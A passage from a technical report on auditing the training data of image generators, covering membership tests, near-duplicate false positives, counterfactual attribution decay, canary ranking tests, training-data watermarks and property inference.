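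Use of a collection was much easier to detect. With 13 matched pairs, a statistical test at the 5% level had an 80% chance of detecting that the developer had used the collection. When the researchers replaced the twin with another run of the same stage on the same data in a different order, they needed 14 pairs. When they replaced it with the public model from before that stage, they needed 87.

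The experiment also found an effect like the one in the Harry Potter example. The new model got better at predicting scientific papers that the researchers never inserted, probably because it had trained on similar papers. Log-likelihood per token, a measure of how well a model predicts text, rose by an average of 0.042 for these papers. Inserting a paper added only 0.023 beyond the change in its matched partner. An auditor who compared the two models without held-out partners could therefore have mistaken a general improvement on scientific papers for evidence that the model had trained on particular ones.

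These results come from a small language model that processed most documents once in its final stage of training, so the figures may not apply to image generators. But the auditor in the experiment had far more to work with than any customer of a commercial service, and single documents were still hard to identify.

### False positives among near-duplicates

A test can have a low false positive rate overall and a high one for pictures that resemble the training data. Rezaei and Liu showed this with image classifiers, which label pictures instead of generating them. They ran several membership tests on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. For the training pictures that scored highest, they searched a separate public collection for the most similar pictures with the same label. The classifier had not trained on these pictures, so any that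 a test flagged were false positives.

For the three tests that worked at low error rates, the false positive rate among these neighbours was between 3 and 1,842 times the rate among ordinary non-members. In the most extreme case, it rose from 0.003% to about 5%.

Rezaei and Liu describe how a company could use this in court. The auditor presents a list of flagged pictures and a low false positive rate. The company, which does not need to know how the test works, finds similar pictures that it could not have trained on and asks the judge to run the test on them. If the test flags many of them, the auditor's stated error rate becomes much less convincing. Rezaei and Liu argue that membership tests can detect that a classifier trained on something from a group of similar pictures, but cannot reliably identify which one. They add that they need a larger public collection to measure how the effect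 varies with similarity.

In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of training on an exact item from the effect of training on its near-duplicates. They made four versions of each training set, with the item and its near-duplicates each either present or absent. They then fine-tuned a language model on news text, where many sites publish slightly different versions of the same article. A test calibrated to falsely flag 1% of absent articles flagged 99.7% of those that had a near-duplicate in the training data. For articles without near-duplicates, the error rate stayed close to 1%. Removing close duplicates before training did not solve the problem, because the less similar versions that remained still caused false positives.

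The researchers ran a similar experiment on CIFAR-10 classifiers, using altered copies of the pictures. A test calibrated to a 5% false-positive rate had an actual rate of 59% when the training data contained close copies of a picture but not the picture itself. When they recalibrated the test to allow for the copies, it flagged 11% of the pictures that were in the training data and 11% of those that were not, so it gave no information about whether the exact file was used. The language models, however, did retain some trace of the exact text. Neither experiment involved an image generator, so it is unclear how much a generator retains of one particular version.

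How much near-duplicates matter depends on the claim. Most near-duplicates of a photograph are resized or cropped copies of it, so a positive result may still show that the developer used the photographer's work. It would not show that the developer took the file from the photographer's website, since a licensed agency might have supplied a copy. If two photographers took nearly the same picture from the same place, a positive result for one picture may be due to the other. Liu, Liu and colleagues recommend that auditors report evidence about the group of similar items, and make claims about the exact item only if they can rule out near-duplicates.

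### Replies from people who develop the tests

Some developers of membership tests accept that proof for a single item is out of reach and aim instead for a list with a limited share of errors. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, start by comparing each suspect item with *n* known non-members:

$$p = \frac{1 + (\text{number of known non-members that look at least as much like members})}{n+1}$$

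If 4 of 999 known non-members look at least as much like members as the suspect item does, *p* is 5/1,000, or 0.005. A standard procedure chooses a cutoff based on how many items have low *p*-values. With 100 suspects and a target of 5% errors, for example, it can accept ten items if the tenth-lowest *p*-value is 0.005 or less. The researchers also estimate how many of the suspects are members, which lets them accept more items without exceeding the target.

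On Wikipedia text, with a target of 5%, non-members made up an average of 4.94% of the list. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) offers a similar guarantee that auditors can add to existing tests.

This procedure addresses the problem of rare members but not Zhang and colleagues' objection, because its error guarantee assumes that the known non-members come from the same distribution as the non-members among the suspects. This held in the experiment because the researchers had randomly split one set of non-members in two. A real claimant would have to use newer or unpublished work, as the researchers suggest, and Zhang and colleagues reject those substitutes.

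A developer can also make the tests less effective by altering the data. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) considers an accused company that rewrites text before training without changing its meaning, and concludes that current tests are not robust enough for a court dispute. The developer of an image generator could replace the captions, as many already do for ordinary reasons. A negative result would then be even weaker evidence that the images were not used.

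### Why reproducing the picture counts as proof

Zhang and colleagues do accept some kinds of evidence, such as a random item that the owner planted before publication, which allows a ranking test with a known limit on its error rate. They also accept extraction, in which the model reproduces a substantial part of the work.

Extraction avoids the need for a model trained without the picture, because a model that never trained on a sufficiently distinctive picture would almost never produce it. Let $P$ be the set of prompts tried and $U$ the set of plausible outputs for those prompts. If all those outputs are about equally likely, then approximately

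$$\text{FPR} \lesssim \frac{|P|}{|U|}$$

where the bars mean the number of items in a set. If someone tries 10,000 prompts and there are a trillion plausible pictures, the chance of producing the target by accident is at most about one in 100 million. Nobody can count the plausible pictures, and they are never equally likely, so this is a guide to judgement more than a calculation.

A match is more convincing when the generator could have produced many other images. There are far more alternatives to a film frame than to a plain blue sky, which explains the accidental matches on CIFAR-10. A detailed prompt also reduces the alternatives, so the frames that Midjourney produced from the short prompt "screencap" are unusually strong evidence. More attempts make an accidental match more likely, so an investigator should record the prompts that failed.

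Extraction is still subject to the problem of near-duplicates, because the model may have learned the frame from a copy.

### Removing a picture from a trained model

In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (*Nature Communications*, August 2026), Dai and Gifford could make the comparison that outsiders can't because they built their models for the purpose. They count a picture as a cause of an output if the output would have been different without it.

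The researchers' generator is an ensemble of separate diffusion models, each trained on a different part of the data. At each denoising step, the ensemble averages the models' predictions. To see what it would have produced without a given picture, the researchers switch off every model that trained on that picture and generate again with the same prompt and starting noise. This removes the picture's influence completely and requires no retraining.

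It is difficult to remove one picture from an ensemble without losing another. Dai and Gifford give each picture its own code, with a 1 for each model that trains on it and a 0 for each model that doesn't. All codes have the same number of 1s. With four models, for example, picture A might have the code 1100 and picture B the code 1010. Removing A switches off models 1 and 2 but leaves model 3, which trained on B. This works for any pair because two different codes with the same number of 1s each have a 1 where the other has a 0. Four models allow six codes with two 1s, while 20 models allow 184,756 codes with ten 1s, more than the number of pictures in the largest training set they used.

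The researchers then compare the original output $y$ with every alternative $y'_i$, the output the ensemble gives without item $i$. The counterfactual radius is the largest difference:

$$\text{CR}(y) = \max_i \; d(y, y'_i)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two pictures. An item can be one picture, all pictures of one person, or all pictures by one artist. A small radius means that no single item changed the output much.

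Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 pictures from seven public collections, including handwritten digits, celebrity portraits and paintings. They calculated the radius for 25 to 100 outputs from each ensemble. The average radius fell by roughly the same proportion with each tenfold increase in training pictures (a power law), a pattern they call attribution decay. The power law fit fairly closely when they measured distance in pixels ($R^2$ of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit) and more loosely when they used CLIP ($R^2$ of 0.59).

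One ensemble was trained on public-domain works by 744 artists, and for one of its outputs the researchers show all 744 alternatives, each made without one of the artists. They compared two ensembles trained on art, and the radius was significantly smaller for the one with more data. In one example from a model trained on 50,000 artworks, the training picture closest to the output was a landscape by Thomas Jones, but removing all of Jones's work left the output largely unchanged. In an example from a model trained on 1,336 artworks, removing all work by the painter of the closest match changed the output substantially. The finding about artists is less secure than the one about single pictures because it rests on only these two ensembles.

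The decline might have come from the ensemble's unusual design. To check this, Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 ordinary diffusion models from scratch on handwritten digits. They trained one on a set of 256 digits, one on a set of 1,024, and each of the other 1,280 on one of these sets with a single digit left out. The radius was again smaller for the larger set. This supports the method, but only for tiny pictures and training sets far smaller than a commercial one.

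Each removal is also a smaller share of a larger training set. To control for this, the researchers split the digits into 96 groups and removed one group at a time, so that each removal was about 1% of the data at every size. The radius still fell as the training set grew. It also fell with size when they used text prompts, and when they trained on every picture the same number of times.

They also tested the common practice of attributing an output to the training picture it most resembles. If the closest picture is the cause, removing it from the training set should change the output enough to break the match. If the match survives, the attribution was wrong. Removing an unrelated picture can also break a match by chance, so they divided the share of matches that survived when the closest picture was removed by the share that survived when a random one was removed. For example, if 60% survived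 the first removal and 80% the second, the false attribution rate would be 75%. This rate rose with the size of the training set. An artist who finds a moderately similar output should therefore be cautious about assuming their work caused it.

### Membership and attribution

These results don't show that a developer did not use a picture, because they measure how the training data affected an output (attribution) rather than whether a picture was in the training data (membership). Dai and Gifford knew that every picture they removed had been in the training set, yet many of these pictures made almost no difference to the outputs.

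Dai and Gifford limit their conclusion to removing one item at a time, so their study does not show that a whole collection has no effect. Suppose a model learned to draw a bridge from 300 photographs, each by a different person. It would probably draw the bridge just as well if one photograph were removed, but it might not draw it at all if all 300 were. Other researchers are working on groups. *GUDA*, a method from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, estimates what a diffusion model would have produced without a whole group of training pictures, such as those in one artistic style.

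Dai and Gifford suggest that unattributable outputs could appear to refute access, copyright law's requirement that the accused had an opportunity to copy the work. But if a company's records show that it trained on a picture, they still show this even when an output would have been the same without that picture. Dai and Gifford also describe how a company could keep generating until it gets an output with a very small radius. Such an output would look independent of each picture in the training set, including those the company had no permission to use.

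However, attribution decay does limit what a black-box membership test can find, because the test has only the outputs to work with. If removing a picture changes none of them, the test gives the same result whether or not the developer used it. Its true positive rate then equals its false positive rate, which is no better than guessing. More generally, for any test,

$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} \le \Delta$$

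where $\Delta$ is the largest difference that including the picture makes to the probability of any result the auditor could observe. If $\Delta$ is 0.02, a test with a false positive rate of 1% can flag at most 3% of members.

Dai and Gifford measured $\Delta$ for ordinary outputs, not for the queries an auditor would choose. A membership test uses a picture's own caption, or the picture itself, to find the outputs that the picture is most likely to have affected. A photograph of a harbour might make no difference to a thousand generated portraits but a slight difference to a picture generated from the photograph's caption. Qi and colleagues' results on Stable Diffusion suggest that some trace survives in a model with hundreds of millions of training pictures, unless other differences between the groups explain the results. Faint traces can also add up across a collection, as they did for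 Banaei and colleagues.

### From 160,000 pictures to a billion

Commercial generators may train on a billion pictures, about 6,000 times as many as the largest ensemble used. The ensembles differed in size by a factor of about 640, so applying the trend to commercial models means extending it beyond the range the researchers measured. The decline probably continues at that scale, since it appeared in every check, but its size is unknown, and two of the collections showed different rates.

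The average may also hide large differences between subjects. Dai and Gifford suspect that attribution decays because large collections contain the same information many times over. A billion web pictures include millions of cats but perhaps only three photographs of a particular village chapel. If someone asks for that chapel, one of those photographs could strongly affect the output, even though the training set is enormous. The collections in the study, such as digits and faces, contain few subjects this rare.

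Memorised pictures are the clearest exception. Dai and Gifford acknowledge that a model trained on a billion pictures can still produce a near-identical copy, at a rate of around one in a million. Carlini and colleagues found that such pictures usually have many duplicates in the training data. Removing one of 100 copies would probably change nothing, so an output could closely match a picture without depending on any single file. Removing all 100 would probably stop the model from reproducing it, so an auditor should treat all the copies as one item. Dai and Gifford also suggest that removing duplicates before training, which usually reduces copying, might make outputs easier to attribute because fewer pictures would carry the same information.

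Gizmodo reported that the study made it "impossible" for artists to prove that AI had used their work, and MIT News repeated the word in its summary of the article. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) applied the finding to most images from models with large training sets. The paper's title includes "often", but the researchers are partly responsible for the stronger claim, since they call attribution "practically impossible" on current diffusion models in their discussion. They did not measure how often it fails on a commercial generator. The only outputs they counted that no single training item affected at all were 14 out of 3,731, from a model that drew black-and-white digits. Yavuz's headline, *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find* (2026), is more accurate. Gizmodo also wrote that an output would stay the same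 without an artist's work even if it looked exactly like that work, but the paper treats near-identical copies as an exception.

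## Marks placed in images before training

A training-data mark is a hidden signal that an owner adds to images before publishing them. The owner picks the mark at random from many possible ones. When a suspect model appears, the owner compares its response to that mark with its response to the marks the owner did not pick. Researchers call a random item planted in data for this purpose a canary. With this method, the owner doesn't need a second model trained on everything except the marked images.

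### The ranking test

Zhang and colleagues show that this design limits the risk of a false accusation. For images, the test could work like this:

1. The owner creates a set $X$ of possible marks, for example 1,000 faint patterns.
2. The owner draws one mark, $x$, at random and keeps the whole set secret.
3. The owner publishes pictures that carry $x$.
4. When a suspect model appears, the owner scores every mark in $X$ by how strongly the model responds to it, for instance by generating pictures and measuring how much of each pattern they contain.
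5. The owner ranks the marks by score and accuses the developer only if $x$ is among the top $k$.

Suppose the developer never used the marked pictures. Whatever the model is like, it produces some ranking of the 1,000 marks, and only $k$ marks fit into the top $k$ places. The owner drew $x$ at random, and the draw had no effect on the model, so

$$\Pr[x \text{ ranks in the top } k] \le \frac{k}{|X|}$$

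where $|X|$ is the number of marks. This holds for every model the developer could have trained without the pictures. The owner therefore does not need to know what else was in the training data or how the training worked. Ordinary membership tests have no such limit, because chance did not choose the picture they examine.

With 1,000 marks and a *k* of 10, the false positive rate is at most 1%. The owner can accuse the developer at that error rate if the true mark ranks fourth, but the result is inconclusive if it ranks 40th. Requiring the true mark to rank first lowers the limit to 0.1%, the lowest that 1,000 marks allow. The owner can lower it further by splitting the pictures into two batches and drawing a separate mark for each. The chance that both marks reach the top 10 by luck is then at most 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000.

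Some patterns will score higher than others on any model. For example, a faint warm tint might score high on a model trained on many sunsets. The bound still holds, because the tint had only one chance in 1,000 of becoming the owner's mark.

The draw has to be random, because the guarantee no longer holds if the owner looks through the patterns and picks one that suits the pictures. A court would have only the owner's word for how the draw was done, so it would help if a notary made the draw and kept a sealed copy of the set of patterns.

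The random choice of mark must also be independent of the rest of the training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest a canary that carries no useful information, such as a random string in a web page's hidden code that hardly anyone but a crawler will read. An invented cartoon animal would be a poor mark because fans might draw it. A faint pattern is safer, although reposted copies also carry it.

The owner has to fix *k* in advance and count every model tested. If an owner tests 20 services at a 1% false positive rate each, the chance of at least one false accusation can reach 20%.

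The bound applies only to false accusations. Experiments are needed to show whether a model trained on the marked pictures will rank the mark highly.

### Two versions of each picture

*A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2024) uses the same principle with only two candidates per picture. The owner makes two versions of each picture that look alike to people but carry marks as different from each other as possible. The owner then tosses a coin to choose which version to publish and keeps the other private. Later, the owner runs a membership test on both versions to see which looks more like training data.

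If the developer did not use the pictures, the published version should win about half the time. In 100 pairs, it would win 60 or more by chance only about 3% of the time. The method uses a sequential test, which lets the owner check pictures one at a time and stop once the evidence is strong enough. The false positive rate stays below the chosen limit however often the owner checks the running total.

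The method worked on image classifiers, a visual encoder (a network that turns pictures into numbers), CLIP and the language model Llama 2. *Instance-Level Data-Use Auditing of Visual ML Models* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2025) later extended the approach to single pictures, again on classifiers, encoders and CLIP. Neither set of experiments included an image generator.

An image generator would probably be harder to test. Qi and colleagues found that compression and noise hide most of a small edit to a submitted picture, and the two versions here differ only by a small edit. If the membership test picked the published version 52% of the time, a statistical test at the 5% level would need about 3,900 pictures for an 80% chance of detecting that they were used in training. At 55%, it would need about 620.

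### From classifiers to generators

Marking images to trace training goes back to work on classifiers. In 2020, Sablayrolles and colleagues introduced "radioactive data". As Huang and colleagues describe it, the owner of the images picks a random direction for each class of picture, such as cats, in the space of numbers that a network uses to represent images. The owner then slightly changes some of the pictures to shift their numbers in that class's direction. If a classifier trains on these pictures, its final-layer parameters tend to point the same way.

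The false positive rate can be calculated from geometry. In 512 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and any fixed one is usually within 0.09 of zero, and a similarity of at least 0.2 would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 draws. This is a version of the ranking test in which every direction is a possible mark.

Radioactive data requires access to the classifier's final layer, and Huang and colleagues point out that it also assumes the owner controls the whole training set, including the labels. Later methods relaxed this assumption. *Anonymity Unveiled* (2024) reports a test on classifiers in which 100 users each marked 25 pictures, or 0.1% of the training set. An auditor can submit any picture to a classifier and see its response directly, but many generators return only new pictures, so the mark has to show up in those.

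### Marks that appear in the outputs

In *DIAGNOSIS*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed that a fine-tuned generator can learn to reproduce an almost invisible change in its training images. They warp each picture slightly, as if it were on a stretched rubber sheet, and train a small network to recognise the warp. To test a suspect model, they generate 50 pictures with it and count how many the network flags.

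The decision rule compares this share, $\alpha$, with the share $\beta$ that the network wrongly flags among the owner's unwarped pictures:

$$\sqrt{N-1}\,(\alpha - \beta - 0.05) > t\,\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

$N$ is the number of generated pictures, and $t$ is about 1.68 for 50 pictures. If $\beta$ is zero, $\alpha$ must exceed 13.1%, so at least seven of the 50 pictures must show the warp.

In each of nine settings, the researchers fine-tuned 20 models on marked pictures and 20 on unmarked ones, and they classified all 360 correctly. On average, 91.2% of a model's outputs showed the warp if it had trained on marked pictures, and 5.1% if it had not. With only 20 unmarked models per setting, these results are still compatible with a false positive rate of up to 14% in any one setting. If the nine settings are similar enough to pool, the limit falls to about 2%.

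Wang and colleagues also tried a rare pairing of caption and image, in which they warped only some of the pictures and began those pictures' captions with the meaningless word "tq". The auditor then puts "tq" in the prompts. The table gives the share of outputs that showed the warp after fine-tuning Stable Diffusion v1 on a set of Pokémon pictures.

| Share of pictures marked | Warp only | Warp and the word "tq" |
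|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 92% |
| 5% | 2% | 100% |
| 10% | 12% | 100% |
| 20% | 14% | 100% |
| 50% | 38% | 100% |
| 100% | 96% | not tested |

Without the word "tq" in the captions, the method needed about a fifth of the pictures to carry the warp before enough outputs showed it. With the word, 2% was more than enough, probably because no other picture in the set had "tq" in its caption. But an auditor can use such a word only if the developer keeps the original captions.

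### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods are designed to make the mark less visible and harder to lose. *Harnessing Frequency Spectrum Insights for Image Copyright Protection Against Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shuai and colleagues, 2025) presents CoprGuard, which hides a small watermark image in the fine detail of every picture. A separate network extracts the hidden image from a suspect model's outputs and measures its similarity to the original. Stable Diffusion's encoder tends to erase fine detail, so CoprGuard includes a component that partly restores the watermark before extraction.

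Ho, Satheesh and colleagues (2026), in *SpectralCanary*, put the mark in the broad areas of light and colour instead. They use the Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves. Slow waves, or low frequencies, carry the broad areas, and fast ones carry edges and texture. Every picture moves slightly towards one fixed picture of fruit:

$$\hat{X} = X + \alpha M (V - X)$$

where $X$ and $V$ are the waves of the original and of the fruit picture, and $M$ is 1 for the slowest waves and falls towards 0 for faster ones. The strength $\alpha$ is 0.02, so the broadest features move 2% of the way. Marking a picture takes 0.39 seconds on an ordinary processor. In a test with equal amounts of change, marks in low frequencies transferred to the fine-tuned model more reliably than marks in higher ones.

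HMARK, which Li, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested on portraits, changes a picture's meaning slightly, for example by making a person look a little older or altering their make-up. A news photographer might find this unacceptable. The change encodes eight bits. If the owner chose them at random, a model that never saw the pictures would have at most a 1 in 256 chance of matching all eight, so this method comes close to a ranking test.

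| Method | Share of pictures marked | Model | Outputs checked | Detection | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAGNOSIS | 100%, or 20% with "tq" | Stable Diffusion v1 and v2, fine-tuned | 50 | 180 of 180 models | 0 of 180 models |
| CoprGuard | 10% to 100% | small diffusion models, trained from scratch | 10,000 | all models | 0 of 10 models per setting |
| CoprGuard | 10% to 100% | Stable Diffusion v1, fine-tuned | 300 | all models | 0 of 25 models per setting |
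| HMARK | 100% of 10,000 portraits | face generator, fine-tuned | scored one at a time | 100% of outputs | about 3% of outputs, if the groups were equal in size |
| SpectralCanary | 100% of up to 1,000 pictures | Stable Diffusion v1.5 and v3.5, fine-tuned | scored one at a time | 91.1% of outputs | 1% of outputs |

The HMARK figure is calculated from the method's overall accuracy of 98.57%, with no missed marks. The SpectralCanary figure is an average over eight settings. Ho and colleagues combined 30 outputs into one decision per model, and 94.8% of those decisions were correct.

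Only HMARK's design comes close to the ranking test's guarantee, and its developers did not use it that way. The false positive rates in the table come from models trained without the mark, and for SpectralCanary those models had trained on unmarked versions of the same pictures. An innocent developer's model would have trained on different pictures, perhaps ones with a similar overall tint. Ho and colleagues report statistical tests that remain significant at the one-in-a-quadrillion level, but these show only that a suspect model differs from the reference models, not that the chance of a false accusation is one in a quadrillion. The researchers advise against treating a positive result as proof on its own.

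An owner could close this gap by preparing 1,000 candidate pictures instead of the single fruit picture, drawing one at random, and later training a detector for each candidate. This would take more computing but no cooperation from the developer. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* describes a similar method for text, which hides invisible characters in documents and ranks the true mark against held-out ones. On fine-tuned language models, it detected 96.7% of cases with no false positives.

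### Losing the mark on the way into training

Developers rarely train on pictures exactly as they find them. Ho and colleagues compared four methods after changing the training set in one of three ways. They randomly cropped, flipped and recoloured the pictures, had a language model rewrite the captions, or had Stable Diffusion 2.1 redraw every picture. The methods included DIAGNOSIS, SIREN and EnTruth. SIREN adds a faint signal embedded by a trained neural network. EnTruth adds a few conspicuous pictures that share a template and a trigger word, and in this test they made up 0.5% of the training set. The table gives each method's accuracy on models based on Stable Diffusion v3.5, where guessing would score 50%.

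| Method | Unchanged | Cropped and recoloured | New captions | Redrawn pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpectralCanary | 100% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| SIREN | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| EnTruth | 82% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| DIAGNOSIS | 64% | 89% | 73% | 65% |

Every method had a weak point. SpectralCanary, the most reliable overall, did little better than guessing after the cropping and colour changes that many training programs apply by default. EnTruth failed when the images were given new captions, because this removed its trigger word. DIAGNOSIS was perfect on the older Stable Diffusion v1.5 with unchanged data but much weaker on v3.5, so an owner who marks pictures today cannot be sure the mark will work on future models.

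CoprGuard's developers report perfect detection after JPEG compression, blurring, rotation and scaling, but every training picture in those tests carried the mark, which is the easiest case to detect.

A developer could also remove marks deliberately. Anyone who learns which fruit picture SpectralCanary used, and its settings, can reverse the formula almost exactly. Without that knowledge, the strongest attack that Ho and colleagues tried erased the mark only by considerably reducing image quality. Visible marks are easier to filter out. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) adapted ordinary image-recognition networks to find watermarks in web-scraped training data, and a developer could use the same kind of detector to discard those pictures. *Anytime-Valid Detection of Unauthorized Data Use in Authentication and Machine Learning Systems*, a Duke University dissertation, includes AcidWash,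 a system that cleans marked training data to make auditing less effective.

*Visual Watermarking in the Era of Diffusion Models* (2025) warns that marks from different owners could also interfere with one another. If thousands of photographers each nudge their pictures in a different direction, the nudges may partly cancel out in a model trained on all of them.

### Evidence at pre-training scale

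Almost all of this evidence comes from fine-tuning. Ho and colleagues fine-tuned for 80 passes over the pictures. The mark was undetectable before fine-tuning, but after five passes the detector flagged 73% of outputs at a false positive rate of 1%. They did not test the one or two passes typical of pre-training or mix the marked pictures into a larger unmarked collection.

The experiments that trained models from scratch were small. Wang and colleagues trained the generator VQ Diffusion on bird photographs, and the warp appeared in 96% of its outputs, compared with 6% for a model trained without marked data. The CoprGuard paper describes training on faces and on ImageNet pictures at 128 by 128 pixels, and acknowledges that the experiments did not include training a text-to-image model from scratch.

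CoprGuard's developers also describe it as reliable when only 1% of the training pictures are marked. At 1%, the watermark appeared in 0% to 1.2% of the models' outputs. The default rule flags a model only if more than 5% of its outputs contain the watermark, so it would have flagged none of these models. A lower threshold might work, since no outputs from unmarked models contained the watermark, but the paper reports accuracy only when at least 10% of the training pictures are marked.

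One percent of a billion pictures is 10 million. A photographer with 5,000 pictures would contribute 0.0005%, or 2,000 times less. If the share of marked outputs shrank in proportion, an auditor would need hundreds of thousands of random outputs to find a marked one. Prompts that resemble the photographer's own captions should improve the odds, but nobody has measured by how much.

There is some reason to expect a mark to survive at this scale, since it would appear in 5,000 pictures, and most of the pictures that Stable Diffusion memorised appeared in its data at least 100 times. Several open generators also reproduce the "Getty Images" watermark, but that mark is bold and very common. A mark that people cannot see may be harder for a generator to learn, because the data contains many other faint regularities.

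Work on text has gone a little further. For *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025), researchers wrote documents about an invented dish called Heritage Pie and mixed them into the training data for small language models. They pre-trained the models from scratch in a single pass over 100 million tokens, still a tiny fraction of what commercial models use. An equivalent for images would be many photographs or drawings of an invented object with an invented name.

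*RECOVER*, a 2026 paper on a method for fine-tuned models, points out that marks cannot help with pictures that are already on the web. An owner could replace the old files with marked ones, but a developer may have collected the originals years ago, and the marks would only show training on the new files.

### Why provenance metadata is different

Provenance metadata records where a file came from. OpenAI, for example, attaches C2PA records to its images. The camera, editing program or image generator that creates a C2PA record signs it cryptographically, so anyone can check who issued it and whether the file has changed since. The record can also include a statement that the owner does not permit AI training.

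A model does not learn an image's C2PA record, because the training software uses only the pixels and a caption, not the file's metadata. A website may also have stripped the metadata on upload. Two copies of a photograph, one with a C2PA record and one without, have identical pixels, so no test of the outputs could show which copy the developer used.

A C2PA record on a generated image identifies the program that made it but does not list the program's training images. Some generators also hide a watermark in the pixels of their outputs. Whether that watermark carries over to other models trained on those outputs is a separate question.

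Metadata can still be useful before training, when a crawler could read it and skip the file. It can also be useful afterwards if someone gains access to the developer's stored copies, because any metadata that survived in them would link a file to its owner without any need to query the model.

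## Estimating the make-up of the data from many outputs

Unlike planted marks and membership tests, property inference does not depend on particular pictures. For example, to estimate what share of the doctors in the training data were women, researchers generate many pictures of doctors and use the share of women in them as the estimate. A bias probe collects outputs in much the same way, from neutral prompts such as "a photo of a doctor", but usually to describe how the generator behaves rather than what is in its training data.

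Counting how often a category appears in the outputs is easy, but knowing how far its share there differs from its share in the training data is much harder. So it helps to start with models whose data the researchers controlled.

### Counting when the data is known

In *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2021) estimated the share of men in the training data of generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of image generator that learns to make pictures a second network mistakes for real ones. They trained 40 GANs on celebrity portraits, each with 40,000 training pictures, of which between 30% and 70% showed men. They then generated 20,000 random pictures from each GAN, had a separate network label every picture as a man or a woman, and took the share of men as their estimate. On average, the estimate was 2.4 percentage points from the true share.

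When they estimated the share of young people in a collection of Asian faces, the average error was 9.7 points. The classifier was probably the main cause, since it labelled only about 80% of faces correctly. Suppose a classifier flags a share *a* of the pictures that have a feature and wrongly flags a share *b* of those that don't. If the true share is *p*, the auditor observes

$$q = ap + b(1-p), \quad \text{so} \quad p = \frac{q-b}{a-b}$$

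If *a* is 80% and *b* is 20%, the classifier labels 62% of people as young in a set where 70% are. The second formula recovers the 70% if the classifier makes mistakes at the same rates on generated pictures as on the real ones used to measure *a* and *b*.

Zhou and colleagues also trained 100 reference GANs on known mixtures. A GAN turns a list of random numbers into a picture, and they searched for 100 lists whose pictures together gave the right share on all the reference models. They then fed those lists to the GAN under investigation. The average error for gender was 9.8 points, much worse than with 20,000 random pictures, but the method needs far fewer queries. It also requires choosing the numbers a picture starts from, which customers of a commercial service usually can't do.

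An auditor could also use reference models more simply, by training generators on sets with 60%, 70% and 80% men and recording the share of men in each one's images. If men made up 78% of the 70% model's images, a suspect service with the same share in its images would probably have been trained on about 70% men. This assumes that the service distorts proportions in the same way as the auditor's models.

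*PriSampler* (Hu and Pang, 2023) found similarly small errors for diffusion models. Hu and Pang trained 20 models on sets of 1,000 or 50,000 celebrity faces, 10% to 50% of them men, and estimated the share of men from generated pictures alone. The average error ranged from 1.04 percentage points for the best of four model types to 3.88 for the worst, and the largest single error was 6.8. Estimates settled after about 500 generated pictures. At that number, with a true share of 30%, chance alone typically shifts the estimate by about two points, so generating many more would not have helped much. The estimates also improved as a model's training progressed and its pictures became more realistic.

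The estimated proportions can also help test whether a particular picture was used in training. Zhou and colleagues adjusted an existing membership test on GANs according to how common each picture's features seemed to be in the training data, and its AUC rose from 52% to 61%.

These generators produced only faces and took no prompts, so "the share of men" meant the share in the whole training set. A commercial generator trains on pictures of almost everything, and a prompt such as "doctor" relates to only a small, loosely defined part of them. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey of safety research on diffusion models, cites only Hu and Pang's experiments on property inference, so there is little direct evidence of how well the method works at a larger scale.

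### How many pictures a model needs to imitate someone

An auditor may be able to judge roughly how many pictures of a named person, or by a named artist, the training data contained. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, looked for the number of training pictures at which a generator starts to draw a recognisable likeness or style. They call this number the imitation threshold.

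The direct way to find how the number of pictures of a person affects a generator's outputs would be to train many copies of the generator, each with a different number of pictures of that person. One study estimated that this would cost $10 million for a person with 100,000 pictures. It instead compared different people within an existing model, assuming that the result for someone with 300 pictures would be the same for anyone else with 300.

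Researchers chose 400 names in each of four groups and searched the captions of Stable Diffusion's training data for each name. On average, only 60% of the pictures whose caption mentioned a name showed that person or that artist's style, so they used recognition networks to correct the counts. They then generated 1,000 pictures for each name and measured how similar these were to the training pictures. They sorted the names by number of training pictures and used an algorithm to find the first point at which similarity jumped.

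| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical art | Modern art |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

The abstract gives a range of 200 to 600 pictures, which leaves out the lowest of these figures. As a check on the celebrity threshold, 15 people rated generated pictures of 40 celebrities. Their judgements of who was recognisable agreed with the threshold 82.5% of the time.

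The exceptions show how much the counts depend on captions. Stable Diffusion drew a good likeness of the actor Thandiwe Newton although only 172 training pictures seemed to show her. Another 12,177 had captions that used the older spelling "Thandie Newton". The model drew a poor likeness of Cacee Cobb despite 706 training pictures, probably because she was alone in only six of them.

If Stable Diffusion 1.5 can draw a recognisable version of a little-known politician, its training data probably contained at least a couple of hundred pictures of that person. The inference is weaker for a closed service, because nobody has measured how many pictures it needs, and it might have learned the likeness through fine-tuning or found it in a web search. The inference also gives only a rough minimum, since a person with 1,000 pictures in the data and one with 100,000 may both be recognisable.

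A generator's failure to imitate someone is poor evidence that their work was absent from the training data. Verma and colleagues suggest that legal claims are less likely to be true for people below the threshold. That may be right for claims about imitation, but a developer who trained on 50 of an illustrator's drawings still used them. A stock photographer could have thousands of pictures in the data and never reach the threshold, because the captions describe the scenes without naming the photographer.

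### Gender in LAION and in the models trained on it

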